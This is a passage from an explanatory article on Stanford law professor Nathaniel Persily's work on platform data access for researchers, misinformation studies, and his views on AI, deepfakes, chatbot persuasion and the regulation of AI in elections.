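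Persily resigned as co-chair in 2020 to work on that year's election. In a statement that Social Science One posted in October, he called the experience necessary for designing any later partnership. He promised to keep pressing for government regulation.

### A legal duty to share data

Persily published a draft law, the Platform Transparency and Accountability Act, in October 2021. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had just released internal research on harms the company knew about. In *A Proposal for Researcher Access to Platform Data* (Persily, 2021), he argued that the public should not have to depend on whistleblowers for such information. Hendrix (2021) explained in *Stanford Professor Proposes "Platform Transparency and Accountability Act"* that a new FTC division would approve university research projects and oversee access to platform data.

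Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar soon proposed a similar bill under nearly the same name, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center wrote in *The Platform Transparency and Accountability Act* that Persily's Senate testimony that October had informed the senators' bill. The early version applied to platforms with at least 25 million monthly American users and gave data access only to university researchers, according to a summary by Coons's office.

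The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023) doubled the user threshold and admitted researchers from nonprofit organizations. The National Science Foundation would judge each project's scientific merit. The FTC would set the privacy rules, which could include encryption, secure rooms or online environments, and logs of every keystroke. Researchers could not obtain private messages, fingerprints and other biometric data, or precise locations. They could not try to identify people in the data, and government agencies could not demand the data from them.

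The bill also addressed the liability that had worried Facebook in 2020. A platform that followed the rules would be immune from lawsuits over the release of the data. If a platform refused to share data, the FTC could treat the refusal as an unfair business practice, and the researcher or their institution could ask a court to order access.

The bill would make researchers less dependent on a company's goodwill, but some of its safeguards would make them more dependent on two government agencies. The FTC would review papers before publication to check for personal information and trade secrets, whereas Social Science One had not let Facebook review findings at all. Nobody could go to court over the agencies' decisions to approve or reject a project.

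Coons and Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the latest version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), on December 1, 2025. Coons's office publicized it in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). PolicySoup's *S. 3292 (119th) Bill Overview* describes the same division of work between the NSF and FTC and threshold of 50 million users. The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

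### The European rule

The European Union already has a legal duty of this kind, in Article 40 of its Digital Services Act of 2022. That October, Just Security's *Dawning Digital Data Access via New EU Law* (2022) quoted Persily calling data access "the linchpin for all other social media issues". The two approaches compare as follows:

| | US bill (2023 text) | EU Article 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
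| Services covered | Social platforms with at least 50 million monthly US users | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
| Researchers | From US universities and nonprofits, but not law enforcement or intelligence agencies | From research organizations, independent of commercial interests |
| Purpose | Noncommercial research in the public interest on platform activity | Research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, and on efforts to reduce them |
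| Who approves | NSF, with the FTC setting privacy rules | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Grounds for a company to object | It cannot supply the data, sharing would endanger security or privacy, or the safeguards are too weak | It does not have the data, or sharing would seriously endanger security or confidential information |
| Penalty for refusing | FTC enforcement or a court order | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

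Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under Article 40 since October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Many applications go to Ireland's regulator because Meta, Google and TikTok have their European headquarters there. A separate provision gives researchers access to data already public on a platform. The European Commission can fine platforms that obstruct that access, and no American regulator has a comparable power. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for such obstruction.

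### Research without the platforms' help

Researchers can also get data from users who agree to share it. The 2023 bill would protect researchers from lawsuits for using this method or for automatically collecting public posts, as long as they took reasonable steps to protect privacy. Persily and his co-authors used a browser extension to collect data from consenting users for a 2023 study in *Nature*.

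Five experiments found that searching online to check a false article made people more likely to believe it, according to the abstract on Persily's Stanford Law School page. Media literacy courses often recommend such searches. The researchers combined survey answers with records from a browser extension and found the effect mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality information. They concluded that these searches can lead people into "data voids", where unreliable sites support a false story and few reliable ones address it.

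This explanation is less certain than the main finding. Search results depend partly on the words a person types, and someone inclined to believe a story may search for it differently. Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, while its effect on belief in true stories from mainstream sources was inconsistent. These effects may have changed since the study, now that many search engines show an AI-written answer above the links.

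Persily also co-wrote a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus* on how much harm false stories do, a question his 2017 essay had left open. The study combined surveys with Twitter data on 139 widely shared articles to estimate how many users had both seen a story and were likely to believe it. Users who saw false stories and were likely to believe them tended to hold more extreme political views and to see the stories earlier than others did. In simulations, common platform measures against misinformation only modestly reduced the number of likely believers who saw a false story, and their effect shrank quickly the longer platforms waited to act after it began to spread. In 2017, Persily had similarly complained that Facebook's fact-checking labels usually appeared after a popular false story had done its damage.

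## Persily's views and work on AI and democracy

In his main essay on AI, *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (Persily, 2024), Persily returned to the subject of online falsehoods and argued that the panic about deepfakes was a bigger problem for democracy than the deepfakes were. Deepfakes are realistic but false images or recordings of a person, and by 2024 anyone could make them with generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Surveys found that most Americans expected AI-made disinformation to determine that year's presidential election.

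The essay came out on September 24, 2024, six weeks before the vote, so part of it was prediction. Stanford's website also lists it under July 2025, for a reprint in a UCLA law journal, and under March 1, 2026. The 2026 entry opens with the same paragraph as the original and does not appear to be a new version.

Persily wrote it for *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection modeled on the Federalist Papers, the essays that urged Americans to ratify their Constitution. According to Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024), he led the project with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the computer scientist Alex Pentland and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The 12 essays take different positions. The economist John Cochrane argued that regulating AI threatens democracy and AI itself does not. Some contributors worked for OpenAI and Google, which any such rules would cover.

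### The argument

Persily starts from the idea that AI helps everyone, good or bad, do what they were already trying to do. In one of his examples, a foreign intelligence service whose staff speak the target country's language badly can now produce fluent disinformation at low cost. In another, a challenger who cannot afford advertisements, a jingle or volunteers to talk to voters can use AI to compete with a well-funded incumbent.

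Cheaper production most helps those who were held back by cost, including both underfunded challengers and foreign propagandists. Whether democracy gains or loses overall depends on how the extra material affects voters.

In a remark on Stanford Law School's website, Persily gives two possible reasons to fear deepfakes and other synthetic media: they might be "uniquely persuasive", or they might reach an audience that other media cannot. A deepfake that meets neither condition adds one more false story to the many already circulating in the country.

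Finally, if people constantly hear that AI fakes are everywhere and will swing the election, they may stop believing real news and recordings too. Persily thought the loss of trust caused by this panic would harm democracy more than an occasional deepfake. His work on voter fraud also distinguished the threat itself from people's beliefs about it.

Persily was careful about how much to blame on technology. In his slides for *Democracy and Elections in the Age of AI*, he answered the question of how AI might affect elections with "We don't really know" and ranked technology below larger social and political forces.

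### Deepfakes in the 2024 and 2026 elections

The prediction about deepfakes held up well in 2024. On a podcast recorded after the elections, Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI and democracy*, Persily said there had been millions of examples around the world but few that had any impact, since a fake that nobody sees cannot persuade anyone. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and similarly concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

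Election results are a crude measure of harm, though. *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia* (Woolley 2026), a Portuguese translation of a 2025 article Woolley wrote with Dean Jackson, describes chatbots that imitated politicians, cartoon avatars that campaigns used to soften a candidate's image, and fake intimate images of women running for office. The fake images can humiliate a candidate or discourage other women from running without changing any votes, and Persily's test of persuasion and reach would miss that harm.

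By 2026, campaigns were openly using deepfakes. Feilian Huang and Yujia Liu call that year's midterm campaign the first in which generative AI was a routine tool of persuasion, according to the abstract of their paper on Legal Theory Blog (*Huang & Liu on the First AI-Saturated Election*, 2026). Party committees aired synthetic videos of their opponents, voters received manipulated mailers, and foreign actors spread fabricated news footage. *Death by a Thousand Cuts in the AI Revolution* (Scheckner, 2026) reproduces a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for US Senate in Texas, which the National Republican Senatorial Committee generated and posted on X.

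This fits Persily's starting point, since parties have always attacked their opponents. It also weakens one of his reasons for calm after 2024, because a national party committee already has an audience for whatever it posts. But a record of how campaigns used deepfakes is not evidence that the deepfakes changed anyone's mind.

### Doubt about real recordings

On the podcast, Persily said that politicians dismissing true material as fake was a more common problem in 2024 than fakes fooling voters. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage these politicians gain the "liar's dividend". As deepfakes improve, claims that a real recording is fake become more believable.

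Experiments support this. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that politicians can gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake, and that this works across the political spectrum. It worked better against written reports than against video, where deepfakes should matter most, although that may change as people get used to convincing fake video. In their academic article on these experiments, the researchers also found that the denials did not lower general trust in the media.

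Denials by politicians also differ from the panic that the essay blames. A closer test is *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow. In two survey experiments, a general warning about deepfakes did not help people spot fakes, but made them more likely to think real political videos were fake.

Persily's mechanism therefore seems real, at least over the length of a survey. His larger claim, that panic about deepfakes does more harm than the deepfakes themselves, is much harder to test. Testing it would require evidence that the doubt lasts and spreads to other media, and a common scale for comparing lost trust with the harm from deepfakes. His own study of voter fraud also suggests caution, because turnout hardly varied with distrust.

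Russ Altman, the podcast's host, suggested that some extra skepticism might be healthy. Persily disagreed, saying that most of the information people come across in daily life is true, so general suspicion makes decisions harder and lying easier. He also expected people to retreat to sources their own side trusts, which would leave Democrats and Republicans without any shared authority.

### Persuasion by chatbots

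Recent experiments suggest that a chatbot can persuade voters by answering their objections one by one, which no advertisement can do. It doesn't need to deceive anyone about who is speaking to do this.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether talking with a chatbot changes voters' support for a candidate. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election, and measured their support on a 100-point scale before and after.

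| Election | Participants | Average shift among people who leaned the other way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris; 1.5 points toward Donald Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The shift toward Harris was roughly four times the effect of video advertisements tested in earlier presidential elections. The chatbots persuaded mostly by offering facts and evidence, some of it wrong, and were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts.

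The study's participants had agreed to take part, but a campaign would first have to get voters to start the conversation. That may not be much of an obstacle for the companies that run popular chatbots. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that millions of people already use chatbots to find information about elections.

The law professor Eugene Volokh had raised this possibility at the launch of *The Digitalist Papers*, in a conversation with Persily that the Hoover Institution (2024) transcribed. Volokh said that because one vote rarely decides anything, many people will ask a chatbot about a ballot measure or a candidate for the state legislature and go with its answer rather than do their own research. He said this could turn a company's economic power into political power.

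By Persily's own test, chatbots are a stronger reason for concern than deepfakes because they can be unusually persuasive and reach a large audience. His essay mentions AI that talks to voters, but as a help to candidates without money. The evidence from 2024 supports his view of fake images, but it does not settle what happens when voters routinely ask chatbots about politics.

### Bias and the power of AI companies

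Persily told Volokh that bias cannot be removed from AI, even in principle. Early image generators drew a woman every time a user asked for a nurse. About 80% of American nurses are women, so one could argue that four in five pictures should show a woman, or that half should, or that the pictures should deliberately correct the imbalance in society. The right share would also differ from country to country. Google ran into trouble when it adjusted its Gemini model for diversity and the model produced historical figures who had never existed.

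Political questions are even harder. Users will ask which of two candidates is closer to being a communist, and the chatbot must either refuse or say something that one side will resent. Volokh thought the law could not require AI to be neutral between viewpoints, since a useful answer has to favor plausible arguments over absurd ones. Persily agreed that companies could still clearly go wrong, for example by offering a chatbot that answers questions about Harris but not about Trump. He suggested giving users more control over the political slant of answers, but admitted that this would also be difficult.

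If no answer is neutral, the number of companies giving answers matters a great deal. Persily sees the potential for competition as the main difference between AI and social media. A dominant social network sets the rules for a place where people speak to each other, whereas an AI company sells a tool, and others can build competing tools if they have access to open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and adapt. On the podcast he said that more than 60,000 variants of open models were available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. He called the choice between a few dominant companies and wide access "the democracy question when it comes to AI".

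Persily acknowledged that open AI models can do harm. He considered the surge in AI-made child sexual abuse imagery the clearest harm of the first years after ChatGPT, and he blamed open image models for it. Terrorists, criminals and hostile governments can also use open models. He thought society might have to accept these harms and "join arms and jump off that cliff together".

Altman objected that his Stanford laboratory could not afford the computing power to adapt the largest open models. Persily expected smaller and cheaper ones to fill the gap. Those may be enough for many specialized tasks, but it is less clear that they would weaken the big companies' hold on the general chatbots that voters consult.

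### What he would regulate

Persily thinks some regulation is inevitable because courts will make rules if legislatures do not. Somebody has to decide whether a company may train a model on copyrighted work, and who pays when a chatbot falsely accuses a person of a crime. He described rules on AI in political advertisements as "low hanging fruit" and favored disclosure rules to keep cloned voices from misleading people.

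Many states have since passed laws of this kind. Huang and Liu count 33 states with statutes on AI-generated election content by September 2026. Most of these statutes require disclosure, and a few ban some content outright. By then, federal courts had permanently blocked California's rules on distributor liability. Those rulings do not show that requiring a simple label on an advertisement is unlawful, but they suggest that regulating this content is harder than Persily implied. Persily, who teaches First Amendment law, pointed out on the podcast that the Constitution protects anonymous speech. The Federalist Papers were published under a pen name. Bots benefit from the same anonymity, which makes it harder for people to judge a message by who sent it.

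He proposed that outside auditors check the AI models themselves, as auditors check companies' accounts. AI companies would pay the auditors, and regulators would police conflicts of interest, so that companies were no longer "checking their own homework". His reason was that governments cannot hire enough experts. He said that Stanford's computer science graduates were being offered $250,000 a year at 22, and that the European Union's AI Act, which relies on official expertise, would be very difficult to enforce. The Act's drafters had spent years on a text that did not cover generative AI and had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared.

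The proposal has two weaknesses. A government that lacks the experts to examine models will also struggle to tell a good audit from a bad one, although it would need fewer experts to do so. An audit also covers only the model that a company releases, not the thousands of versions that other people make from an open one. Persily himself said it was a mistake to treat AI as a few companies that a government can simply regulate, so his two main recommendations are in tension.

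He said little in either conversation about catastrophic risk, and what he did say concerned who controls AI. He warned that giving technologists free rein was "inviting real risk", spoke of terrorists and hostile states having powerful models, and said it would be bad for democracies if an authoritarian government won the race to build the most powerful model. He did not discuss human extinction or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

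His teaching does cover these subjects. For the first session, the syllabus for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) assigns both *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues against that scenario. The last session deals partly with existential risk. But Persily teaches the course with a philosopher and two computer scientists, and a reading list with opposing views is not evidence of what any of them believes.

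### The political science task force

In fall 2025, the American Political Science Association created a task force on AI, with Persily, Joshua Tucker and Taeku Lee as co-chairs, according to APSA (2026). Persily and Tucker, who also co-edited the 2020 volume about social media, edited the task force's report, *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (2026). Close to 60 scholars wrote the book's twelve chapters, on subjects including elections, public opinion, the labor market, national security and research methods.

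The editors released drafts on May 6, 2026. Persily explained in Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026) that the topic was changing too fast to wait for formal publication. Cambridge University Press planned to publish the book later that year. Stanford's entry dates the book October 1, 2026 but still lists it as forthcoming, so the date may only have been a plan.

*Introduction* (2026), the opening chapter, identifies four concerns that run through the volume:

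- **Corporate power.** A small number of AI companies have unprecedented power.
- **Opaque and unrepeatable results.** Researchers cannot see how a model reaches an answer, and may not get the same answer twice.
- **Bias.** AI systems can favor some groups or views over others.
- **No agreed benchmarks.** Scholars have no common standard for evaluating the systems.

The second and fourth concerns affect political science as well as politics. If a researcher uses a chatbot to sort thousands of speeches by topic, and the company then changes the model, others may be unable to reproduce the result. Persily had faced a similar problem with Facebook's data.

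An epilogue covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and the questions they raise for political science. The editors expressed both "anxiety and excitement" about AI and wanted political scientists to help steer it rather than leave the job to computer scientists. The chapters present their authors' conclusions, which Persily, as an editor, does not necessarily share.

### The Law AI Initiative

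Persily's other main work on AI at Stanford is with the Law AI Initiative, which connects existing centers and laboratories at the law school. Besides liftlab, Stanford Law School's *AI Initiative* lists a center on the legal profession and RegLab, which works on regulation and government. Their researchers work with courts and agencies and study whether AI can help people who cannot afford a lawyer. The Initiative also trains practicing lawyers and policymakers.

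Persily is cautious about lawyers relying on chatbots, which can invent cases. Students in his own classes may use AI for their papers, but they fail if he finds a single invented fact or source. He sees more promise for AI in government offices with huge backlogs of claims, such as those for Social Security and veterans' benefits. AI could draft a decision on each claim, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to a human. Persily answered the objection that a machine should not decide who gets a disability payment by saying that the present system promises human review to people whose claims no human is reviewing.
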